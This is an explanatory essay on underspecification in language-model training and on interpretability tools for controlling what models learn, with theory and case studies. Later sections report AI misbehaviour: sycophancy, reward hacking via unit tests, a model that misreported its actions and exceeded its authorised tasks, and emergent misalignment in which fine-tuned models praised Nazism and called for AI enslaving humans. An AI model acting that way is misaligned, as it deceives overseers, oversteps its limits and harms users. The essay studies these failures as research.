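# Training on data alone, and whether separating a network's learned concepts gives control over what it learns

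## How models are trained and what it would mean to control what they learn

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the preceding text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which engineers do not set by hand. Developers choose examples and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's output falls short of the wanted output. A training program then changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss. The *gradient* gives the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest and how steeply the loss would rise, and each step moves the weights in the opposite direction.

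Developers usually want a model to have certain properties, such as being honest, being careful with medical questions, or not being swayed by a user's job title. Properties like these, which people can name and which a text or a behaviour can have, are *concepts*. Training texts each have many properties at once rather than presenting one concept in isolation, so a model may fit every example and still learn a concept that nobody meant to teach. One remedy is better data. Another, from interpretability (the study of what trained networks compute internally), is to break the network's internal activity into parts that people can name, then use those parts to decide what training teaches.

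### From raw text to a reward

A developer might want an assistant that is helpful and does not flatter. If a user shows it a business plan that leaves out the rent, the assistant should point that out, no matter how proud the user seems.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. For the larger model, with 32 billion weights, these stages took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and everything after them took about nine days.

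At this point the developer has specified only the training text. The corpus contains both blunt reviews and fawning letters, and predicting either kind well lowers the loss. The resulting model is also not yet an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model fresh from pretraining, continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then keeps going with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

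Those later stages are collectively called post-training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good responses, and the network learns to predict each response token by token. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's version as training on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". For the business plan, an ideal response might thank the user, point out the missing rent, offer a corrected budget and end with some encouragement, all in five bullet points. The example specifies the words but not whether the lesson is to look for missing costs, to be warm, to end with encouragement or to write in bullet points, and the network may well learn all of these together.

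Preference optimisation uses preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. A developer can train a second network, the reward model, to predict the marks, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Lambert points out that training now acts on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. But the mark is a single bit, so it doesn't record why the rater preferred a response. If the rater picks the answer that finds the missing rent, and that answer is also the more admiring of the two, the pair supports both lessons equally well.

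In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward. High-scoring responses become more likely. Where a rule can check the result, as with a sum or a computer program, the rule can do the scoring, and practitioners call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No simple rule can check for flattery, so that score has to come from a reward model, users' ratings or some mixture. OpenAI weighs whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published behaviour guidelines, and whether users like them. Even a checkable reward can be the same for a model that solves a programming task and a model that passes by reading the unit tests, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

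A little mathematics makes the gap exact. Developers commonly maximise the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. The best possible solution to that problem gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β )

where π₀ is the starting model's probability and r is the reward. Say the starting model gives two answers equally often, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 0.5. At the optimum the better-rated answer is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. Why the rewards differ does not enter into it.

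In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) treat the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept that affects the score. The developer intended some of these concepts, such as helpfulness or safety, while others merely correlate with approval. If finding the rent accounts for 0.6 of the better answer's lead and praising the founder accounts for 0.4, the optimiser receives only the total, 1. Several different rules therefore fit the training data equally well, which is called *underspecification*. When the model acquires a concept that the developer did not mean to teach, the result is *off-target learning*. Bhalla and colleagues say this produces sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overly stylised writing. Treating the reward as a sum assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. In practice, warm answers are often agreeable too,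 so the assumption is weakest in the cases that cause trouble.

### Reading and changing a network from the inside

As a network processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. A *feature* is a measurable pattern in activations, often a direction in the space of these vectors, that researchers take to represent a concept.

One way to find a direction for flattery is to collect activations while the network processes flattering answers and again while it processes candid ones, average each set, and subtract the candid average from the flattering one. The difference is a vector, v, that points from candour towards flattery. For any new activation z, the inner product ⟨z, v⟩ plus a constant gives a score, and a high score suggests flattery. A small classifier of this sort is called a *probe*. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must think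 of the concept before building one. A *sparse autoencoder*, which needs no labels, is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People or other models name the features afterwards. The ideal behind both tools is *disentanglement*, the separation of the network's internal representation into parts that each correspond to one concept.

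*Steering* means adding or removing a feature direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* reported an early case in May 2024. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had found a feature for unsafe code in their Claude Sonnet model. When they strengthened it, the model wrote code with an exploitable bug, and when they suppressed it, the code was harmless. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that steering with directions for general critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, reduces sycophancy (flattery) in the Gemma and Qwen models. The reduction was 68% as large in Gemma, and 98% as large in Qwen, as the reduction from a direction built specifically for sycophancy.

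Steering a finished model does not change what it has learned, however. Its weights stay the same, and the flattery returns when the steering stops. A network can also contain a concept without using it. Fel and colleagues separate *expression*, how much of a concept appears in a model's outputs or activations, from *reliance*, whether the model bases its output on that concept. A model that screens job applications may represent the applicant's gender and still give the same score when only the gender changes. Likewise, a reward model can acceptably detect that an answer agrees with the user, as long as it does not prefer the answer for that reason. Removing every trace of a concept would often be a mistake. For example, a model has to rely on the concept of harm to refuse a harmful request.

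### The proposal

Thomas McGrath, co-founder and chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in February 2026 that developers should use interpretability tools during training. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, he describes current practice as guess and check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the reward in a way that seems likely to help, and repeat. He borrows a distinction from control theory between open-loop controllers, which run a fixed programme, like a toaster on a timer, and closed-loop controllers, which measure the result and correct it as they run, like a thermostat. He says training is mostly open-loop. This seems a little harsh, since evaluation and adjustment are themselves a kind of feedback, but that feedback is slow and concerns the model's behaviour rather than what any one example contributed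 to it.

To close the loop, developers would have to see which features a given example strengthens, then accept some of those changes and refuse others. The model answer about the business plan might strengthen features for checking costs, for warmth and for praise, and the developer would keep the first two. McGrath's own example separates arithmetic from talking like a pirate. He also wants developers to be able to guide the choice in ordinary language. A rater who writes "good catch on the rent, but stop calling people visionaries" gives far more information than a mark or a score, and conventional training discards most of it. In the longer term, he imagines a language model that monitors what is learned from every input and uses a written set of principles to decide what to keep.

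A developer could also pursue the same goal with data, by adding pairs in which a warm and candid answer is preferred to a warm and flattering one. McGrath grants that other methods would work in simple cases, but his argument concerns the lessons that nobody anticipates. Any corpus contains a vast number of accidental regularities, and a developer who relies on data alone must guess which of them will matter. In reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't even have a fixed text to read beforehand, because the model produces the material as it trains. The case for feature-level tools over careful data work largely depends on whether they find these unanticipated lessons, which is an empirical question.

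The proposal has since become more specific. A *feature-level intervention* is a change to data, reward, activations or gradients that a developer chooses using a model's features. Bhalla and colleagues group several of these by where they act. The developer can drop training examples in which flattery seems to explain the preference label, or subtract a flattery score s from the reward, so that r becomes r − λs for some strength λ. The developer can also prompt for flattery or steer the model towards it during training, then remove the prompt or steering afterwards. The reasoning is that if the prompt or steering already accounts for the flattery in the preferred answers, training is less likely to build it into the weights. Fel and colleagues formulate the problem as minimising the ordinary training objective while keeping a measure of the unwanted expression or reliance below a set limit.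 In practice they add that measure, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the loss.

McGrath acknowledges that developers can select among a network's features only as well as they can identify them. He says current tools rely heavily on linear decompositions, although networks also represent things along curved surfaces. The meaning of a feature may also drift during training, which would leave the tools out of date. When he wrote, the techniques available to Goodfire could shape relatively simple behaviours.

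Goodfire, which produced both *Anatomy of Post-Training* and the paper by Fel and colleagues, also sells interpretability tools. Its *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico, a platform for understanding and debugging models. Silico costs enterprise customers $1,000 per seat per month, and research engagements can easily reach seven figures, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with the company's chief technology officer. In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, as reported in its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. By November it was one of four outside assessors with access to OpenAI's internal systems, where its researchers will analyse models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These commercial interests are a reason to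 give extra weight to checks by people with no stake in the results, though they don't make the results wrong. One outside researcher, Naomi Saphra of Boston University, told Booth in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the technique of Fel and colleagues "could be a breakthrough", and that its practical use will depend partly on whether the gains justify the human effort of identifying and interpreting the patterns. Booth writes that the models used to test the technique were roughly one three-hundredth the size of frontier systems.

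### Five tests of reliable control

If a developer intervenes on a flattery feature and the assistant then flatters less on a test set, the intervention has had an effect, but reliable control requires much more.

*Selectivity* means that only the target concept changes. If the target is flattery, the assistant should still be kind and still agree with users who are right. Agreeing with a true statement resembles flattery, so a crude intervention could suppress both. Ordinary post-training can also mix concepts together. Bhalla and colleagues cite work in which models came to entangle the morality of an output with its grammar. An experiment that measures only flattery cannot detect such damage, so experimenters also have to measure related behaviours.

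*Coverage* concerns the concepts that nobody has listed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that was markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked it. A sycophancy probe would have helped only if someone had thought to build and run one. Booth notes the same limit in Goodfire's method, which works only on concepts that researchers have already catalogued. Tools that propose features without labels might do better, but this is hard to prove because experimenters can count only the unwanted concepts that they planted or that came to light later.

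A model usually keeps changing after an intervention, so control also requires *persistence* under further training. Later stages may bring the flattery back through other data. And when the training objective includes a probe's score, the network can change in a way that lowers the score but keeps the behaviour. Fel and colleagues call this circumvention. They avoid the term obfuscation because it suggests an intent to conceal, whereas on their account gradient descent just makes whatever changes still reduce the loss.

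An intervention to reduce flattery should also meet the requirement of *retained capability*, which means that the model must remain as good at its other work as it was before, or as it would have been after the same training without the intervention. Otherwise, an assistant that replied to every business plan with "I cannot judge that" would count as a success because it never flatters. Studies often test retained capability only lightly. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports that the sceptic and judge directions introduced no errors on a set of 16 facts, which is encouraging but limited evidence, and it describes the preservation of general capability as untested.

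Finally, there is *confirmation by a held-out audit*, a check of the finished model with a tool that was not used in its training. If developers train against a probe and it then gives low scores, the flattery may be gone or the probe may no longer detect it, and developers cannot tell which from the score alone. McGrath himself suggests keeping training tools separate from testing tools. The audit could use human readers to score answers to new prompts, or a different kind of interpretability method, preferably run by people who do not sell the method being tested.

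## Theory: what data leave undetermined, and when concepts can be separated

A developer who wants warmth without flattery can try to choose training examples that produce it, or look for the two concepts inside the network and treat them differently. In theory, if two rules give the same answer on every example, the examples alone can't determine which one the network learns. Nor do a network's activations alone determine how to divide them into concepts. Both problems can be solved under exact mathematical conditions, so the practical question is whether language models meet those conditions.

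### Rules that fit the same data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors that score about equally well on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. The pipeline includes the model's design, the data, the training procedure and the final test. The held-out examples have the same gaps as the training set, so a good score on them does not show which predictor the developer has.

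One of their illustrations involves no neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, so the pair a fitting program returns depends on where its search began. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and under 5% with the second.

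D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict between training and use, in which every well-trained network has the same fault. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous, so a network that diagnoses lesions from photographs scores better if it uses the ink. In an underspecified problem, a predictor with the right structure would score as well as the others, but training may produce one of the others instead. Flattery can arise in either way. If raters reward praise for its own sake, a model that flatters fits their ratings better, and only different ratings will help. But if the admiring answers just happen to be the ones that find the missing rent, the data don't determine whether the model learns to flatter.

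A developer can find out which kind of fault a model has by retraining it. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model from Google, five times on the same text and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. The runs differed only in their random seeds, which fix arbitrary choices such as the initial weights. The resulting models' scores all correlated with human scores at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between the difference in these two scores and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. The training data therefore did not determine how much the models relied on gender, even though all of them scored about equally well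 on the task.

### Two cues and a conflict

A small calculation shows how training chooses among rules that fit. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The intended cue is x₁ = y and the shortcut is x₂ = 3y. One could think of x₁ as a faint signal that an answer found the missing rent, and x₂ as a loud signal that it praised the founder. A linear classifier computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and predicts the sign of s. Any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ > 0 classify every example correctly. That includes (1, 0), which uses only the intended cue, and (0, 1), which uses only the shortcut. It even includes (−1, 1), which counts the intended cue as evidence against the right answer.

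For the usual losses, each example pushes the weights in the direction y·(x₁, x₂), which is (1, 3) whether the label is positive or negative. Gradient descent from zero therefore keeps the weights in the ratio 1 to 3, so they can be written as a and 3a. When the cues conflict, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −3, the intended cue contributes a and the shortcut contributes −9a, so the prediction follows the shortcut. The shortcut's contribution is nine times as large because its input and its weight are each three times as large. Both cues predicted the label perfectly in training, so the outcome depends entirely on their scale.

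The starting point also matters. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent from zero stops at (0.1, 0.3), the smallest weights that fit the data. From (0.9, −0.3), it also moves along (1, 3) but stops at (1, 0). This second classifier fits the same data equally well and gets every conflict right. Random seeds can have a similar effect in much larger networks.

Suppose the developer adds examples with x₁ = y and x₂ = −3y. The intended cue alone still classifies every example correctly, but the shortcut alone no longer does. The *margin* of a linear classifier is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest example. Here it equals (w₁ − 3|w₂|) divided by the length of the weight vector. It is largest when w₂ is zero, so the largest-margin solution ignores the shortcut. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that gradient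 descent on the logistic loss, a standard loss for classifiers, approaches the largest-margin direction whenever a linear rule can classify all the examples correctly. The weights grow without limit while their direction converges, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. *Position* (2026) notes that later work extends the result to a class of deep networks.

Convergence is very slow, however, and the classifier's behavior before it converges depends on the share of conflicting examples. If one example in a hundred is a conflict, the first step still points along (1, 2.94). For a time the classifier is right on 99% of the training set and wrong on every conflict. Eventually w₂ settles near 0.77 while w₁ keeps growing, so the intended cue comes to determine the predictions. If half the examples are conflicts, the first step already points along (1, 0).

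So data can specify a concept if someone knows which conflict the examples should contain. For the assistant, that means pairs in which a blunt answer that points out the missing rent is preferred to an admiring answer that doesn't. No number of additional examples of the original kind would help.

### Why shortcuts are so common

The linear example is a special case because both of its cues are perfect. When cues are noisy, a linear classifier has a single best solution that weights each cue by how well it predicts, and rescaling a cue just rescales its weight. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether shortcuts then lose their advantage by independently varying the predictivity and availability of cues. *Predictivity* is how reliably a cue indicates the label. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the cue from its input,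 for instance because the signal is large. The paper compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, so that justified use of the shortcut did not count against the network.

Linear models were relatively unbiased. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias towards the more available cue, and the bias grew with depth. When the intended cue was right 90% of the time, a network could still rely mainly on a sufficiently available shortcut that was right less often. A standard image network also showed the bias. It had to classify images containing a circle and a square, whose colours served as the two cues, and it relied too heavily on the larger shape's colour. Hermann and colleagues also derive the bias mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, under several simplifying assumptions.

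Which cues a network learns also depends on how simple they are. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a cue's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. In one experiment, they stacked a handwritten digit (0 or 1) on top of a photograph of a vehicle (car or truck), and either one was enough to give the label. Shuffling the digits reduced the network's ability to tell the classes apart to chance, while shuffling the vehicles changed nothing, so the network had ignored the vehicles. On synthetic data, networks relied only on the simplest cue even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. Two common remedies, combining several networks and training on deliberately perturbed inputs, did not fix the problem.

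With the two cues, one set of conflicting examples was enough because the only remaining cue was the intended one. But if the intended concept is complicated, removing one shortcut may lead the network to use the next-simplest one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes such a case in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background, land or water, correlates with the type of bird. The fact that most of the birds were land birds became another shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a bias towards simple rules can do harm even when the groups are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut, if one group is harder for the network to learn than another.

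All these experiments used small networks or images. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that the evidence for extreme simplicity bias came from semi-synthetic datasets, whose features are relatively easy to identify. Its own proof covers networks with one hidden layer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) suggests that shortcut learning may be common to artificial and biological learners, but experiments are needed to determine how strong it is in a large language model.

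### Why observation alone does not reveal the concepts

Developers who cannot foresee every shortcut might instead let an algorithm find the concepts, as a sparse autoencoder is meant to do. This raises the problem of *identifiability*, which is whether the observations determine a unique answer.

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussian variables, each with a bell-shaped distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Say that z₁ is how flattering an answer is and z₂ is how warm it is. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

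u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Rotation preserves distances, so u₁ and u₂ have the same joint distribution as the original pair and are also independent. But changing flattery alone changes both. Any process that turns z₁ and z₂ into text could instead start from u₁ and u₂, undo the rotation and produce the same texts with the same frequencies. The texts alone therefore give an algorithm no basis for choosing flattery and warmth over "flattery minus warmth" and "flattery plus warmth".

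Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the problem is general. For two or more independent variables with any joint density, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. If the variables are not Gaussian, one can stretch each into a Gaussian, rotate, and then reverse the stretching. An unsupervised method that recovers the right concepts in one possible world must therefore get them wrong in another that produces identical data.

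They then tested the methods in use at the time by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors such as shape and position. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without using the true factors as labels. In a later version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they add that different measures of disentanglement do not always identify the same models as disentangled.

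Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows that a disentanglement method must exploit some structure in the data. Real data may have such structure, so they do not conclude that disentanglement is hopeless. The key question about any claim to have found a network's concepts is what assumption was used to identify them.

### Assumptions that make concepts recoverable

Sparse autoencoders assume *sparsity*, meaning that most texts involve only a few of the many possible concepts. An answer that is flattering but not warm might have coordinates (1, 0). After the 45-degree rotation, its coordinates are about (0.71, 0.71), so describing it takes two active features instead of one. If many texts contain only one of the two concepts, the original axes require the fewest active features.

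Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that each representation is a sum of feature directions, with at most K features active at a time, and that the directions are distinct enough for the active features to be recovered from the sum. They also assume richness, meaning that every combination of K features occurs, at sufficiently varied strengths. Under these conditions the decomposition is essentially unique. Any alternative that describes every input exactly with fewer features in total must use at least twice as many of them on some input. Their example is someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk. One word could cover the pair, but describing a tree on its own would then take two, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

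Sparsity seems roughly right for language, since a page about tennis has little to do with algebraic geometry. Richness is harder to believe literally, because nobody has written a text for every combination of concepts. Peng and colleagues tested some consequences of the theory on two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features had close matches in every larger autoencoder they trained, up to 131,072 features. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across autoencoders trained on different collections of text, compared with at most 15% for an older statistical method. These results support the idea that some features are more than artefacts of the autoencoders. However, a stable feature need not match a concept people would name, and the researchers have not yet tested the theory on the activations inside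 a language model's layers, where developers would want to intervene.

The theory also has two gaps that matter for control. First, its guarantee for a dictionary of limited size covers only the most prevalent features, so it might not cover a dangerous habit that is rare. Second, the guarantee is weaker when one concept occurs only alongside another, as flattery occurs only where there is praise. We can then subtract some of the praise direction from the flattery direction and compensate by making the praise feature stronger wherever there is flattery. The sum of the features stays the same, and so do the texts on which each is active. The data therefore determine when the flattery feature is active but not its exact direction, which is a problem for someone who wants to subtract that direction, though it may not be for someone who is only monitoring the model.

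If two features always occur together, no method can separate them using that data alone, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. A dictionary trained only on answers in which praise accompanies good advice could merge the two, just as the classifier confused them in the two-cue problem. Feature-level tools can do better if they draw on other data. The pretraining corpus contains fawning letters with no advice and blunt reviews with plenty, so a network may already represent the two concepts separately, even if they always occur together in the preference data. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect looking inside the network to help.

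*Labels* are a more direct remedy. In the rotation example, a few answers scored for flattery would show which direction in the plane is flattery. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) cites earlier work in which labels on a small percentage of examples were enough for disentanglement. Developers of language models can get such labels from people or from other models. Labels do not guarantee a clean feature, though. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network learned labelled concepts for the handwritten digits 4 and 5. Its scores for those concepts could also be used to predict whether other digits were odd or even, significantly better than guessing. They call this leakage. A flattery feature trained on labels could likewise carry information about warmth, length or the user's mood.

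*Paired views* are two versions of the same item that differ in a known way. If a writer changes only the flattery in an answer, z₁ changes and z₂ does not, but u₁ and u₂ both change. Knowing that exactly one concept changed therefore rules out the rotated axes. Locatello and colleagues mention known relations between samples as a way around their theorem. In text, it is hard to change only one thing. Swapping the name on a job application comes close, but removing the flattery from a letter usually also changes its length and tone.

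*Interventions* can help even without matched pairs. Suppose a developer collects a second set of answers in which the writers vary their flattery twice as widely, without changing how warm they are, so the variance of z₁ rises from 1 to 4. The original variables stay independent, but u₁ and u₂ now have a correlation of 0.6, so the assumption that concepts vary independently rules out u₁ and u₂ as the concepts. Developers can intervene this way by instructing writers or models, but again they have to know that the instruction affected only flattery. These two calculations deal only with rotations, and ruling out every nonlinear transformation takes stronger conditions.

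Labels and carefully chosen pairs make it plausible, although not certain, that a developer can recover a concept they can name. Recovering a concept that nobody has named depends mostly on sparsity, which works best for common concepts that often occur separately. The theoretical guarantee is therefore weaker for the unanticipated lessons that feature-level tools are supposed to catch.

### Does alignment need a theory of how data shape networks?

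Some researchers think developers should not rely on either data or features until they understand how data give rise to features. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning, RLHF and similar methods all work by changing the effective distribution of training data. The data shape the network's internal structure, meaning its representations and the algorithms it runs on them, and that structure determines how the network behaves in new situations. Two networks with the same loss can have different structures, and so behave differently in new situations. Tests on familiar inputs are therefore not enough, and developers need a science of how data shape structure and how structure determines behaviour.

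Up to this point the argument resembles that of D'Amour and colleagues. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues go further and claim that training may end in the wrong place even when the data specify the right behaviour uniquely. Their reason comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers neural networks. Compare a simple, misaligned solution u with a complex, aligned solution v that has a slightly lower loss. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of u is approximately

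λ_gap · log n − loss_gap · n

where loss_gap is how much worse u fits per example and λ_gap is how much more complex v is, on a scale that the theory defines. The penalty for a poor fit grows in proportion to n and the penalty for complexity only with its logarithm, so v wins in the end. Before that, u can be far more probable. If the loss gap is 0.001 and the complexity gap is 10, the simple solution remains ahead until about 117,000 examples. If the two solutions differ only in rare situations, the average loss gap might be ten times smaller, and the crossover then moves to about 1.4 million. An assistant that is candid except with a few unusual users would lose very little on average, so the data would correct it slowly.

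This is a statement about ideal Bayesian inference, and gradient descent is a different procedure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers (the type of network behind language models) learned a regression task, approaching a simpler solution first and a more complex one later, as the theory would suggest. However, the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one had memorised its training tasks. A bias towards simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the intended behaviour is the simple one. The researchers reasonably expect human values to be complicated, but nobody has measured how much a candid assistant and a flattering one differ in complexity.

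They propose work on two skills. "Learning to read" means giving interpretability a mathematical basis. "Learning to write" means finding out which patterns in data produce which structures, so that developers can eventually program behaviour more directly. Knowing which conflicting examples to write would be a simple case of the second skill.

They also answer two objections. One is that trial and error has worked so far and may continue to work. They reply that engineers built steam engines by tinkering but needed thermodynamics to keep them safe once pressures and temperatures became extreme, and that advanced AI will also operate far from familiar conditions. The analogy is a better argument that theory is useful than that it is necessary. D'Amour and colleagues make a more modest recommendation for the same problem, which is to state the behaviour an application requires and then test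 for it directly with inputs designed to expose failures. This approach doesn't require a general theory of learning, though someone still has to think of the right test.

The other objection is that the relation between data, structure and behaviour is too complicated to understand. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that sparse autoencoders have already found rich, interpretable structure in large models, though they concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. A developer who wants to remove flattery from one assistant needs much less understanding than that. The flattery feature has to be close enough to the concept, and training has to respond to the intervention as expected. Experiments can check both without a complete theory, at least for concepts the experimenters already know to look for.

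## Evidence from training on data alone: deployed models and controlled experiments

Deployed language models have picked up habits their developers did not intend, and in a few cases the developer has published an account of how this happened. These accounts cover large models and real training runs, but a commercial update changes many things at once, so its effects are hard to trace to one cause. Controlled experiments change one thing at a time, usually in a smaller or more artificial setting.

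### Unintended habits in deployed models

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and, according to OpenAI, also validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

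Changes can pass when tested separately but fail when combined. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the primary reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.5, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.3. Adding only one signal leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.2. Adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, so reinforcement learning makes flattery more likely.

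OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Its account doesn't mention retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would test the explanation directly. Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, and its measures included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test relied on the same kind of approval that may have caused the fault. The users liked the model, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers had doubts. To limit the harm, OpenAI first changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and then restored the previous version of the model, and it could do both without knowing the cause.

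OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) diagnoses a more trivial habit more fully: ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 and was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions per response were about 78 times as common there as elsewhere.

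OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning responses to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for responses with creatures. The company applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins increased during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI also reuses some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which may have spread the habit further. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many goblins and gremlins, and the investigators also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

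This is better evidence about cause than the GPT-4o account, since OpenAI measured which outputs the suspected reward scored higher and tracked the habit's spread during training. It is still observational, because OpenAI does not describe two training runs that differ only in that reward. Goblins became rarer when OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but that also removed a prompt that encouraged them, so the drop is weak evidence about training. The diagnosis also depended on luck, because a safety researcher had happened to see a few goblins and asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal tics. A habit with no distinctive word, such as conceding a little too quickly to confident users, would have been much harder to find.

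In a more serious case, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to exceed the tasks it had authority to perform. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks without stopping short. Nobody has published evidence that these changes are connected, but a reward that checks only whether a task is complete could explain both, because it reinforces ignoring limits as well as persisting through obstacles. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI will look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning that rewards the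 correct behaviour. The case shows that a leading developer can still get a seriously unintended result and detect it before release, but it does not yet show which data or rewards produced that result.

### Narrow training with broad effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates off-target learning in a controlled experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every response was code with a security flaw and no comment about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. It recommended illegal acts, praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers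 call this effect *emergent misalignment*. Its rate was about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later model, and close to zero in weaker models.

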